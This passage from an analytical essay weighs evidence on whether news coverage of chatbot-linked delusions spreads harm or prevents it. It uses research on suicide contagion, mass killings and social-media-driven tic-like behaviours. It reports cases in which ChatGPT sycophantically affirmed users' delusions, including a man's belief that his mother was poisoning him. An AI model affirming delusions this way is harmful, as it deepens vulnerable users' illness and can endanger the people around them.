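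The form of delusions may be less stable than the slogan implies. Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000 show that delusions of being influenced or controlled became more common after radio and television arrived. Başaran and colleagues cite another Slovenian finding that persecutory delusions increased after Yugoslavia became communist, particularly among people with dissenting views, who may well have had real reasons to feel watched. If culture can change which types of delusion are common as well as their details, illness alone does not determine their form. The total number of people with delusions could still have stayed the same, but such records can't show whether it did.

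### When COVID-19 filled the news

The best natural experiment came in 2020, when a disease unknown a few months earlier dominated the news almost everywhere. In *A description of COVID-19 related delusional content*, Stopford, Maisto and Friedlander (2024) reviewed the files of adults admitted to the psychiatric wards of a large public hospital in Soweto, Johannesburg, between April and September 2020. Of the 451 patients with delusions they analysed, 115 had a delusion that mentioned the virus (25.5%, confidence interval 22% to 30%).

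The delusions had a new subject but were of familiar types. Some patients believed that someone had infected them on purpose or through witchcraft. Others thought they alone had the cure, that the virus was a message from God, or that news reports about the pandemic referred to them. Of the 165 delusions the team classified, 27% were persecutory, 21% grandiose and 17% religious.

Patients who had finished school were more likely to have these delusions (36%, against 20% of the rest). Stopford and colleagues suggest that these patients had seen more information about the pandemic and understood it better. This fits the idea that people build delusions from what they read and hear, but schooling is also associated with many other differences. The theme may also fade quickly. In a small Spanish study that the team cites, the share of patients with delusions about COVID-19 fell from 38.5% to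 13.7% over the first three months.

The Johannesburg study is strong evidence that the content of delusions can change fast, because no delusions could have been about COVID-19 a year earlier. It does not measure incidence. The 25.5% is a proportion of patients already in hospital with delusions, and it could have been the same if twice as many people as usual, or half as many, had become psychotic that winter.

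The study gives weak evidence about whether the news made healthy people ill. If it had, delusions about the virus should have been especially common among patients in their first episode. They were less common, at 21% (39 of 184), compared with 28% (76 of 267) among patients with earlier episodes. But the difference could easily be chance, and the news could still have made some of the 39 ill.

The study also doesn't show that incidence stayed flat. It has no comparison with admissions before the pandemic, and Stopford and colleagues cite research suggesting that the risk of first psychotic symptoms rose, perhaps because of isolation, money worries and fear of infection. People lived through the pandemic as well as following news about it, so the study can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event. The same problem applies to chatbots, because they were gaining users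 while the stories about them spread.

### Copycat crime

Criminologists have had a similar argument about crimes that seem to imitate films or earlier crimes. Surette (1990), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Mechanisms of Copycat Crime*, concluded that the media influence criminals' techniques more than their motivation to commit crime. He later compared media models of crime to a rudder rather than a trigger. A man who already wants to rob a shop may borrow a method from a film, but the film rarely makes a contented viewer become a robber. Surette also found that copying is more common in property crime, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses an emotion.

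Many supposed copycat crimes are poorly supported by evidence. Surette (2015) used seven indicators of copying to score 53 crimes that had been linked to commercial films. Slightly fewer than 40% had enough evidence to count as substantiated, and the evidence was inadequate for about a quarter. Two similar crimes that happen close together and both get press attention can look like an original and a copy even if the second offender never heard of the first crime. Real copies may also go unnoticed when they occur years later or in another place.

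The rival view claims that coverage changes the form and name of delusions without making them more common. That account fits suicide less well, since total suicides rise after heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide, not only those by the reported method. Coverage can therefore sometimes make a harm more common, but whether it does so with delusions needs separate evidence.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence

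*When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) best explains why it is hard to prove that coverage causes harm. The paper proposes a model for rare cases in which mothers with psychosis kill a child. Its main claim is that people's vulnerabilities influence which coverage they follow. A woman with delusions about her child may follow the trial of a similar mother closely because of those delusions. If she later kills her child, her act will resemble the one she read about, but her illness could explain both the reading and the killing, even if the coverage had no effect on her.

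The same problem arises with chatbot-linked delusions. Someone who has begun to suspect that his chatbot is conscious will probably click on stories about conscious chatbots. By the time he sees a doctor, his browser history is full of these stories and his belief matches them, so they can look like the cause even though the belief came first. Vulnerable people may also be more likely to use chatbots. In a survey of 1,003 young adults cited by Bokhari and colleagues, those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use generative AI intensively and to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner. A single survey can't establish whether the risk or the heavy use came first.

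Mohiyeddini's main example is the trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas woman with a long history of psychotic illness who killed her five children in 2001. The prosecution's only mental health expert, who also advised the television drama *Law & Order*, testified that shortly before the killings the programme had aired an episode in which a mother killed her children and was acquitted on grounds of insanity. No such episode existed. The prosecution suggested that Yates had modelled the killings on it, and in 2002 the jury rejected her insanity defence. An appeal court reversed the conviction in 2005 because of the false testimony, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity in 2006.

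Yates's delusions did involve other media. According to a defence expert, she had perceived personal messages from Satan in two feature films before the killings. The films didn't depict what she did, and nothing about how she did it can be traced to them. So a person can absorb media content into a delusion without copying it. One case can't show how often claims of copying are false, but this one shows that a convincing claim can have no factual basis.

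Mohiyeddini's test for influence is a dated change after exposure that the person's earlier state doesn't explain. Either a distinctive detail from the story appears for the first time, or an existing idea becomes measurably more active, for instance because the person starts searching for it far more often. Criminal cases rarely have records good enough for this test, but chatbot cases sometimes do, since a chat log is a dated record of what someone believed from day to day. A researcher could look for the day a user read a well-known story and check whether its details appear in the log only afterwards.

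The model is untested, and the measure of resemblance it requires does not yet exist. It also sets a demanding standard, because a story could have influenced someone without leaving any proof if nobody kept a record. A lack of proof therefore does not by itself favour the view that coverage changes only content.

### What a label can change

A name can change what people report without changing their illness. Suppose a man becomes manic after a divorce, several weeks of poor sleep and heavy use of ChatGPT. Before the label "AI psychosis" existed, his sister might have told the doctor about the divorce and the sleep. Now that she has read about the label, she mentions the chatbot first. The doctor records this, a researcher collects the case, and the next article describes a patient whose trouble began with a chatbot.

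Nielsen and Osler object to the label "AI psychosis" because it lumps different conditions together. One definition, from Au Yeung's team, covers any psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI, so a person whose anxiety and insomnia got worse would have "AI psychosis" without losing touch with reality. Grouping cases by what people believe has a similar problem. The belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment, and the same is probably true of beliefs about chatbots. Nielsen and Osler accept that the label has political uses, but they worry that people will hide an attachment to a chatbot for fear of being called psychotic.

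They also criticize the term "AI-induced psychosis", which implies a simple cause, and compare it to calling an illness "job loss psychosis". They argue that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, we might expect far more cases, because so many people use chatbots. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect but a weak one against a small effect, because nobody has a reliable count of cases.

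The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that names could change people as well as reports. His London Review of Books essay *Making up people* (2006) describes a "looping effect", in which people change in response to being classified and then alter the classification. His main example is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and more and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment. Television talk shows spread the idea that childhood sexual abuse caused the condition, and patients then recovered memories of abuse.

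Hacking's example can support either side, depending on what one counts. He describes the patients as already unhappy, so the total amount of distress may have changed little, as the rival view would predict. But they went on to develop a condition that, in his opinion, nobody had in 1955. Anyone counting cases of multiple personality would have recorded an enormous and real increase. The patients' lives also changed, since they now thought of themselves as several people and had treatment on that basis.

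A loop of this kind could form around chatbots. People who feel that something strange has happened to them can now find a name for it, support groups, and experts who study it. Some may come to remember their conversations as the articles describe them, and expecting harm can produce symptoms. No one has shown that this is happening with chatbots. The patients Hacking described also spent years with therapists who believed in the diagnosis, which is a much stronger influence than a few newspaper articles.

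### How a change of content could still do harm

Even if coverage adds no cases, a change in the content of delusions can matter a great deal, because a person may come to fear someone they are able to attack. Nielsen and Osler mention a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. Had he feared a satellite instead, that belief would not have made her a target. Most people with psychotic disorders are never violent, but studies that Mohiyeddini reviews found that persecutory delusions predicted violence when they came with anger.

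The same review reports that patients were more likely to act on a delusion if they held it with great conviction and looked for evidence to support it. A chatbot can produce such evidence on request. UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat* describes patients whose online conspiracy theories led them to do things they otherwise would not have done. This is one clinician's impression, and nobody can observe what those patients would have done without the theories.

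The content of a delusion can also affect how long an episode lasts. A woman who thinks her radio is sending her messages can switch it off, and the radio can't respond to what she believes. If she thinks her chatbot has chosen her, she has a reason to keep talking to it, and it may well agree with her. If it tells her that her medication is dulling a gift, she may stop taking the medication. Suppose 100 people become delusional each month. If each episode lasts one month, about 100 people are ill at any time, but if episodes last three months, about 300 are. News stories that led people to form delusions about chatbots instead of something else could therefore increase the number of people who are ill at any time without causing new cases.

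The effect could sometimes be the opposite. Bokhari and colleagues describe a patient with a delusion about the internet. His clinician went online with him to test what the belief predicted, and the results counted against it. A belief about a chatbot might be easier to test this way than one about a secret police force.

The cases that fit the scheme least well are brief episodes in people with no known psychiatric history. The idea that illness supplies the form depends on the illness appearing whatever the person read or typed. This is plausible for many first episodes, because people with schizophrenia have no diagnosis before their first one. But Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the people in the press reports had acute and transient psychotic disorder, which starts suddenly, may last only days or weeks, and clears up well. This is a hypothesis, since no one has systematically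 diagnosed them. Bokhari and colleagues also cite three Israeli patients who had been well before they developed psychosis linked to internet use. Loneliness or a recent loss, along with inexperience with technology, was common among them.

If someone is well before such an episode and well again a month later, it is hard to say what illness was bound to come anyway. A defender of the rival view can always suppose a hidden vulnerability, but if every new case is counted as evidence of one, no case could ever count against the view. Bokhari and colleagues admit a similar weakness in the whole literature on technology and delusions, where any new technology in a patient's beliefs can be taken as confirmation. They suggest that researchers should predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies.

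Nielsen and Osler reject the label, but they think chatbots do more than give delusions a new subject. They argue that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot may slowly change a person's sense of what is real, which they call "existential drift". Their argument is about conversation, so it doesn't apply to newspaper articles, which don't reply to their readers. Chatbots could therefore be making some people ill while the coverage affects only how those people describe what happened to them.

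## The view that coverage prevents more harm than it causes

If long conversations with an agreeable chatbot make some people ill, articles about those people could protect others. A reader may realise what is happening to him and stop. Someone in despair may read about a person who came through a similar crisis. Publicity may also push companies to make their chatbots safer, which would protect even users who never follow the news. People who hold this view can accept that coverage harms some readers, as long as it protects more people than it harms.

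### Readers who recognise themselves

The best-documented case is a man from upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT and came to believe that it was conscious and that he had to free it from OpenAI. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to house it and told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. Then he read a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who had spent three weeks believing he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics.

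James still believed in his mission when he started reading the article, but a few paragraphs in he recognised his own experience, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report. He sent the article to friends and contacted the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks had helped to found. He is now a moderator there. By the time he finished the article, he had decided to speak to a professional, according to Gold's 2025 CNN story, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*.

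The timing is fairly good evidence that the article helped James. Mohiyeddini's test for a story's influence is whether exposure is followed by a dated change that the person's earlier state doesn't explain. The test works for benefits as well as harms, and James's account nearly passes it. But he had been deluded for about nine weeks by then and might soon have given up the delusion anyway. Brooks gave up his without reading about anyone like himself. The officials he tried to warn never replied, and Google's chatbot Gemini told him that his discovery could not be real.

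One such case can't show how often this happens. NPR and CNN interviewed the same man, James, so their reports don't count as two cases. Reporters are also more likely to hear about successes. A reader who is helped by an article has a reason to contact the support group it mentions, and the group has put journalists in touch with members. A reader who decides that Brooks was deluded but his own chatbot is conscious will probably contact nobody. But interviews may also miss most of the benefit, because people who closed the chat after one strange evening because of a warning they had read have little to tell a reporter.

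Relatives may be better placed than users to recognise the problem. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 60% of those from relatives and others close to the user described a loss of insight, meaning that the user no longer realised anything was wrong, compared with 22% of those from users themselves. An article might therefore help a relative even if the user is too certain of being well to learn from it. However, 57% of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, so some users may have nobody close enough to notice.

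Recognizing a delusion doesn't always lead to recovery. One of the support group's founders told NPR that his marriage ended after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He had hoped other members could show him how to reach her, but he has given up on that. The group, which has about 200 members, began on Reddit and didn't need newspaper coverage to form, but James found it through the Times article.

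### Stories of people who coped

The evidence on coping stories comes mainly from suicide research. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named the Papageno effect after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno, a bird-catcher, plans to kill himself because he fears he has lost the woman he loves, until three boys remind him that he has other choices.

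The researchers collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers, all from the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared suicides in the week after publication with those in an earlier week, in the regions where the newspaper had many readers. They left a week's gap between the two periods in case television had already reported the story. They then used a statistical method to sort the articles into four groups by similarity of content.

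Suicides tended to fall after only one group of articles, those about people who had thought of suicide but found another way to cope. In one, a singer recalled considering suicide before his first hit. By itself, the study is only weak evidence that such articles prevent suicides. The correlation was −0.11, so whether an article belonged to this group accounted for about 1% of the variation in suicide rates afterward. The group contained only about 43 articles, and the team tested more than 40 features of the coverage, some of which would show a link by chance.

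Suicides tended to rise after articles that focused on expert opinion or statistics, and after those that gave contact details for a support service. The team suspected that newspapers often put experts into otherwise sensational stories. The links with expert quotes and contact details were no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for other features, so the result is no reason to leave out a crisis line. But it does suggest that quoting an expert is not enough to make a story protective. Two-thirds of the chatbot articles reviewed by Chung and colleagues quoted one.

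A much larger test came from "1-800-273-8255", a song the American rapper Logic released in April 2017. Its title is the number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which Americans can now also reach by dialling 988. In the video, a young man close to suicide calls the line, and his life begins to improve. *Association of Logic's hip hop song* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) studied the 34 days when the song got the most attention, following its release and two televised performances.

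The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected in that time, an increase of 6.9% (confidence interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%). The model allowed for celebrity suicides and for the Netflix series about a teenager's suicide, which came out in the same period.

The evidence is stronger for the rise in calls than for the fall in suicides. Suicides did not clearly fall after any one of the three events, and the combined fall was no longer statistically significant when the team added two shorter bursts of attention. One of those bursts was news coverage of the increase in calls, after which calls did not detectably rise further. Calls plausibly save lives, because *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found lower suicidal distress after calls to crisis lines in all nine studies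 it reviewed. But few newspaper articles could match the reach of this song, which people had streamed more than a billion times on Spotify by the end of 2020.

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause, although they measure suicidal thoughts and not deaths. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six trials with 633 participants already vulnerable to suicide. Some participants saw or read a story of someone who had come through a suicidal crisis, and the others got material unrelated to suicide. The stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39). This means the average person who got a coping story had fewer suicidal thoughts than about 59% of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%. The trials followed people for four weeks at most. Four trials also measured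 attitudes to seeking help and found no clear change, which gives little support to the hope that coverage will lead readers to see a doctor.

The best trial in people who have had psychosis found no meaningful benefit from recovery stories. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives*, Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2024) studied 739 adults in England who had experienced psychosis in the previous five years, and randomly gave half of them access to an online collection of several hundred recovery stories. After a year, the two groups differed by 0.07 points on a quality-of-life scale (−0.07 to 0.21). That whole range is below 0.25, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest improvement worth having. A companion trial with 1,023 people who had mental health problems but no recent psychosis found a small gain of 0.13 points (0.01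 to 0.26).

The trial did not test what happened to James, though. Most participants had already used specialist mental health services, so they hardly needed a story to realize that something was wrong. The collection of stories also covered all kinds of mental health problems, whereas James read about a man whose experience with the same chatbot was very like his own. The researchers linked no serious harm to the stories, which is somewhat reassuring.

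The press has published very few coping stories about chatbot use and suicide. Chung and colleagues coded 61 outcomes, and 47 of them were suicides or hospital admissions. Coping stories about delusions are easier to find. The articles about Brooks and James describe how each man came to doubt his belief and what he did next. Brooks told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts when his delusion collapsed and that he is now in therapy. The Times published his story before the earliest article in Chung's sample, so the review may underestimate such coverage.

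There are probably more stories of recovery to tell than the 8 among the 185 accounts in the Human Line survey. The form for relatives didn't ask about recovery, and the raters often disagreed about whether an account described a recovery.

### Lawsuits and product changes

Recognition and coping stories help only people who come across them. A change to ChatGPT reaches all its users, so coverage that led to a safer product could prevent far more harm than those stories could. Two changes OpenAI announced in 2025 show how hard it is to tell whether coverage had this effect.

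Major outlets began reporting on chatbot-linked delusions in spring 2025. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites a Rolling Stone article from 4 May and a New York Times article from 13 June. In August, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become better at detecting mental or emotional distress. Hill and Freedman (2025) mention the announcement in their Times article about Brooks, published a few days later. They had sent OpenAI material from his case before publication, so the company knew the story was coming, but this doesn't show that it acted because of the story.

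Also in August, a California family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, and The Wall Street Journal reported on the Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The week after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would send conversations showing acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. Gold writes that these measures followed reports of delusions and allegations about teenage suicides. The short gap suggests that outside pressure influenced OpenAI. But the lawsuit and the coverage came in the same month, and the family could have sued without press attention.

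In April 2025, before the major stories appeared, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o was too sycophantic. This supports the objection that product changes would have come without the coverage.

Private complaints don't always get results. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article, mentions a woman who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 after her son had a delusional breakdown. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions or paranoia. Even press coverage seemed to have little effect on the industry at first. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025), published in July, said that journalists had been reporting such cases for months while technology companies and their investors said almost nothing. That changed when an investor in OpenAI posted messages that made people worry about his own mental health.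 The earlier articles may have helped his colleagues recognise what they were seeing, but Wilkins's account suggests that they spoke up only when someone they knew seemed to be affected.

Coverage also brought in experts who could investigate. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read about Brooks, studied his full conversations with ChatGPT and published facts about the case that the press had missed. This is one of the better arguments for detailed reporting, since a short item about a deluded man would have given Adler much less reason to look.

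Lawsuits followed too, including one that Brooks filed against OpenAI in November 2025 as part of a group of cases that blamed ChatGPT for deaths and mental health crises. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports Brooks's claim that ChatGPT caused his delusion and ruined his reputation.

The label "AI psychosis" may also have helped. Nielsen and Osler reject it as a psychiatric term but accept that such an eye-catching phrase draws public and political attention to the companies that design chatbots. They argue that provocative language may be one of the few ways to hold those companies to account where there is little regulation.

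But a change that a company makes because of bad publicity may not last if it makes the product less popular. After a public outcry over sycophancy, OpenAI made its next model, GPT-5, less agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

### Stigma and conflicts of interest

Coverage could also discourage people from seeking help, because of the stigma that worries Nielsen and Osler. James uses only his middle name because he fears repercussions at work, and Brooks has spoken of his shame and embarrassment. But Brooks also told CNN that meeting people with similar experiences had saved him, because he realised he was not alone. The label may add to people's shame and the stories may reduce it, but no study has measured which effect is larger for chatbot-linked delusions.

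Another objection is that the claim that coverage is dangerous could serve companies accused of harming their users. They would benefit if the public blamed journalists instead, and they could use the fear of contagion as an excuse to keep transcripts or safety data private. OpenAI did not make this argument in its statements to NPR and CNN. It called the cases in the November lawsuits "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and described its safeguards. If a company does make this argument, its interest is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it. Researchers with no AI products to defend found signs of suicide contagion decades before chatbots existed.

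Other people in this debate have interests too. News organisations gain readers from alarming stories, and The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the article about Brooks, a fact it disclosed to readers. Brooks is now a plaintiff. The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the study by Morrin and colleagues, and two of its other authors receive OpenAI funding for separate research.

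### How much safer chatbots would have to become

Suppose that N people use a chatbot, that it causes a new crisis in a fraction r of them each year, and that news coverage adds A crises a year. If coverage also leads to product changes that cut the risk per user by a fraction f, those changes prevent f × N × r crises a year. Coverage then prevents more crises than it causes if f is greater than A / (N × r).

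The table assumes 800 million users and uses three invented values for the yearly risk, because nobody knows the real value. It can't be worked out from OpenAI's weekly estimates, which don't show how many people are newly ill or why.

| Yearly risk from the chatbot | Cases a year | Fall in risk that offsets 100 added cases | Fall in risk that offsets 1,000 added cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | 12.5% | Impossible |
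| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.125% | 1.25% |

The argument depends on chatbots causing many cases of illness, because then even a slight improvement in their safety outweighs a good deal of contagion. If they cause few, coverage may add more cases than any product change could prevent. If chatbots only supply the content of delusions that people would have had anyway, making them safer won't prevent many cases, though it might shorten some episodes or make them less dangerous.

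Coverage also prevents cases only if it causes a change or speeds one up. In the middle row, a change that cuts the risk by 10% would prevent 800 cases a year. If OpenAI would have made the same change three months later without coverage, then coverage prevented 200 cases, which is still more than the 100 it added. If coverage sped up the change by only one month, it prevented about 67 cases, fewer than it added.

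The same reasoning applies to vivid detail. Suppose a restrained version of a story would have led to the same product change but added 40 cases instead of 100. The vivid detail would then have added 60 cases for no benefit, even if the coverage as a whole did more good than harm. Adler needed the chat transcript to see how ChatGPT had behaved, but neither he nor a regulator needed newspapers to tell millions of readers how someone died.

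Deaths need a separate calculation because a suicide is a greater harm than a month-long delusion. If coverage added 20 suicides a year, safer replies from ChatGPT would have to prevent 20 to offset them. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Preventing one death a year for every 60,000 of those people would be enough. That seems achievable if better replies have any real effect on suicide, but no one has shown that they do.

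Evidence of prevented harm is hard to find because someone who stays well leaves no record. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena et al., 2026) describes a similar difficulty in judging whether reporting guidelines prevent deaths. In the Human Line survey, fewer of the harms with a known start date began after September 2025 than in the six months before. Safer chatbots could explain the decline, but so could the survey's closing date of 2 February 2026, because people who fell ill that winter had little time to recover, find the group and fill in its form.

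## Evidence of imitation in behaviours other than suicide

No study appears to have measured whether delusions spread through the news, so both sides argue from evidence about other behaviours. If coverage causes more cases of delusion, contagion must extend beyond suicide to conditions that people don't choose. If coverage changes only the form and name of distress, publicity should affect how people act or describe their symptoms but leave the number of people in distress about the same.

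### Mass killings

Researchers have argued for a decade about whether one mass killing makes another more likely. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, analysed 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four victims. They wanted to know whether the killings came in bunches, and they used this model:

Expected killings on a given day = baseline + n × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

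The baseline accounts for slow trends and differences between days of the week. Each earlier killing has its own w, which shrinks over time. The number n is how many further killings one killing directly sets off.

In the best fit, each killing led to an average of 0.28 more (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.56), and the effect lasted 13 days on average. By this estimate, a killing adds about 0.02 to the number expected the next day, which is about 0.08 on an average day. For school shootings, the model estimated that each one led to an average of 0.22 more.

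Towers and colleagues suspected that news coverage was responsible, but they measured only timing. The killings did not cluster geographically. National news would produce that pattern, but so would any other national influence. Other parts of the result fit the media explanation less well. The sample mixed public massacres with family killings and other crimes that rarely make national news. The team also found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. But the best estimate for them was also 0.28 (range 0.00 to 0.62), so the data can't show that they are less contagious.

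Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared the real dates of the killings with 500 sets of random dates and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Mohiyeddini attributes the disagreement partly to different definitions, but both teams used the same 232 killings and differed only in their statistical methods.

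Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, convincingly explain why Lankford and Tomek found no evidence of contagion. Lankford and Tomek counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. If contagion exists, there should be more killings than chance predicts in the first few days and fewer after about a week, and by day 14 these differences nearly cancel out. Random timing would put 69% of killings within 14 days, and the contagion model would put 71% there. The real figure was 71%, but the sample was too small to distinguish between such close predictions. When Towers and colleagues looked at the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better. It also did better on 102 later killings that neither team had used.

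That makes it fairly likely that the killings were bunched, but doesn't show why. The rival model in the 2018 comparison assumed a constant rate, so anything that bunched killings would have favoured the contagion model. James Alan Fox, a criminologist, told The Trace (2023), a US news site on gun violence, that outside forces such as economic conditions could cause bunching.

Definitions matter more in the other studies. King and Jacobson's *Random Acts of Violence?* (2017) sorted 323 mass killings by type. Within a single type, such as family or public killings, the time since the last killing did not seem to help predict when the next would happen.

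In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) studied only public mass shootings since 2000, the kind that gets national attention. They counted stories about the shootings in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television programmes and on the Associated Press wire. Coverage rose sharply after shootings, especially in the first three days, but it had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards. This is the most relevant test of the effect of news coverage. Because public mass shootings are rare, however, it can rule out a strong short-term effect but not a weak one.

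The economists Jetter and Walker estimated whether coverage of shootings on ABC's evening news between 2013 and 2016 led to more mass shootings. They used the fact that when a disaster abroad kills many people, television news has less time for shootings, for reasons unrelated to any potential attacker. In a working paper later published as *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), they concluded that an average amount of coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55% of all those in their sample.

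That is hard to believe. Three shootings can be 55% of the total only if there are five or six a week, roughly ten times the rate of mass killings in the Towers data. A definition that broad must include many shootings that arose from private disputes or other crimes, and the evening news is unlikely to have caused most of those. The design also fails if news of a disaster affects potential attackers in some other way.

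The evidence that individual killers copy earlier ones is much better. The man who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School took inspiration from attacks years before. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) cites a study of copycat attackers in which nearly 80% struck more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A study that looks for extra killings within two weeks would miss almost all of this copying.

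Diouane and Silver also fitted their own contagion model to 200 public mass shootings since 1966. They estimate that each shooting whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 later shootings in which the perpetrator died (0.09 to 0.81), perhaps because trials keep survivors in the news. But they didn't measure coverage, and their model allows only effects greater than zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of contagion.

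Research on mass killings gives some support to both views of the chatbot coverage. Mass killings may lead to a few more in the short term. But most documented imitators spent months or years preparing their attacks, and nobody knows how many of them would have attacked anyone without an earlier attack to imitate.

### Tic-like behaviours

Delusions are involuntary, so other involuntary symptoms make a closer comparison. In 2020 and 2021, clinics in several countries saw a wave of teenagers who had suddenly started jerking their limbs and shouting words or phrases. They seemed to have Tourette syndrome, but that usually begins with simple tics at the age of five or six and is three to four times as common in boys. Most of these patients were girls, and their symptoms were elaborate from the start. Doctors diagnosed functional tic-like behaviours, which are involuntary and resemble tics but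 do not come from a tic disorder.

The increase was very large. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* (2026) cites one children's tic clinic where these patients made up 2% of the total in 2018 and 36% in 2021. Part of that change may reflect other patients staying away during lockdowns. If the number of other patients had stayed the same, the number of these patients would have risen about 28-fold, and if it had halved, about 14-fold. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, a systematic review by Cavanna, Spini and colleagues (2024), also cites an English population study that found more than four times as many teenage girls developing tic-like behaviours during the pandemic.

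Many clinicians blamed videos on TikTok and YouTube in which people displayed what they said were tics. In the largest group of patients, 294 people from ten specialist centres, almost 60% said they had seen such material. At a Danish clinic, 27 of 28 had seen it before their symptoms began. These figures are weak evidence because neither has a comparison group of healthy teenagers. Videos about tics were popular, and if 60% of all teenagers had watched them, the patients in the largest group were no more exposed than anyone else.

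The patients' symptoms are better evidence. They resembled the videos more than Tourette syndrome. In Germany, where the best-known performer was a young man, one early study found that eight of 13 patients were male, although nearly everywhere else the great majority were female. The German patients' movements and phrases closely resembled his, and it is hard to explain how these teenagers could have arrived at the same phrases independently. This comes close to meeting Mohiyeddini's requirement that a distinctive detail from the source should appear only after exposure.

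The videos therefore probably influenced the form of the symptoms. It is less clear whether they made healthy teenagers ill, because the pandemic was also causing isolation and anxiety. Functional movement disorders, a wider group of involuntary movements that no neurological disease explains, were also increasing. American specialists diagnosed 60% more new cases in the first eight months of the pandemic, and only 4 of the 45 patients had tic-like behaviours. Distress may have made more people ill, and the videos may have led some of them to develop tics rather than other symptoms. Doctors also became better at recognising the condition, and nearly all the patients in these studies came from specialist clinics, which see an unusual selection of people.

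The pandemic can't explain all the cases, though. Müller‐Vahl and Edwards (2021), in *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic‐like Behaviors*, date the first ones to spring 2019, a year before the lockdowns.

Most patients later improved. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 German patients an average of 26 months after their first assessment. Nineteen had improved, seven had recovered completely, four reported no change and none had got worse. A Canadian clinic followed 83 patients for a year. They improved overall, but between 19% and 25% got worse in each six-month period, according to *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (2026). New cases seem to have become less common since the pandemic, although British clinicians still see them (*Pathways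 to Care for Young People Diagnosed With Functional Tic Like Behaviours*, 2026). The decline doesn't help to identify the cause, because the lockdowns ended and social media users turned to other subjects at around the same time.

### An outbreak at one school

Some researchers describe the wave as a new kind of mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group with no physical cause to explain them. They propose that this one spread through social media alone, whereas earlier outbreaks spread among people who could see one another in person.

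Cavanna and colleagues report one cluster that doesn't fit that description, in which eight girls at the same high school developed tic-like behaviours. All of them had a history of anxiety or low mood. All eight had seen tics in person, and three had also seen them on social media. The simplest explanation is that the symptoms spread mainly between schoolmates, perhaps after one or two of them had picked them up online. Eight cases are too few to establish much more, and no one knows how many other pupils saw the same behaviour without developing it.

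The outbreak suggests that watching someone have a symptom day after day may do more to spread it than hearing about it. Members of an online group where people post their chatbots' revelations have an experience much closer to these girls' than a newspaper reader does, who gets one short description of a stranger.

### Side effects after health news

News coverage can also make people expect to feel ill. In the nocebo effect, expecting harm produces real symptoms. Two unusually well-recorded examples from New Zealand show how the news might cause this effect.

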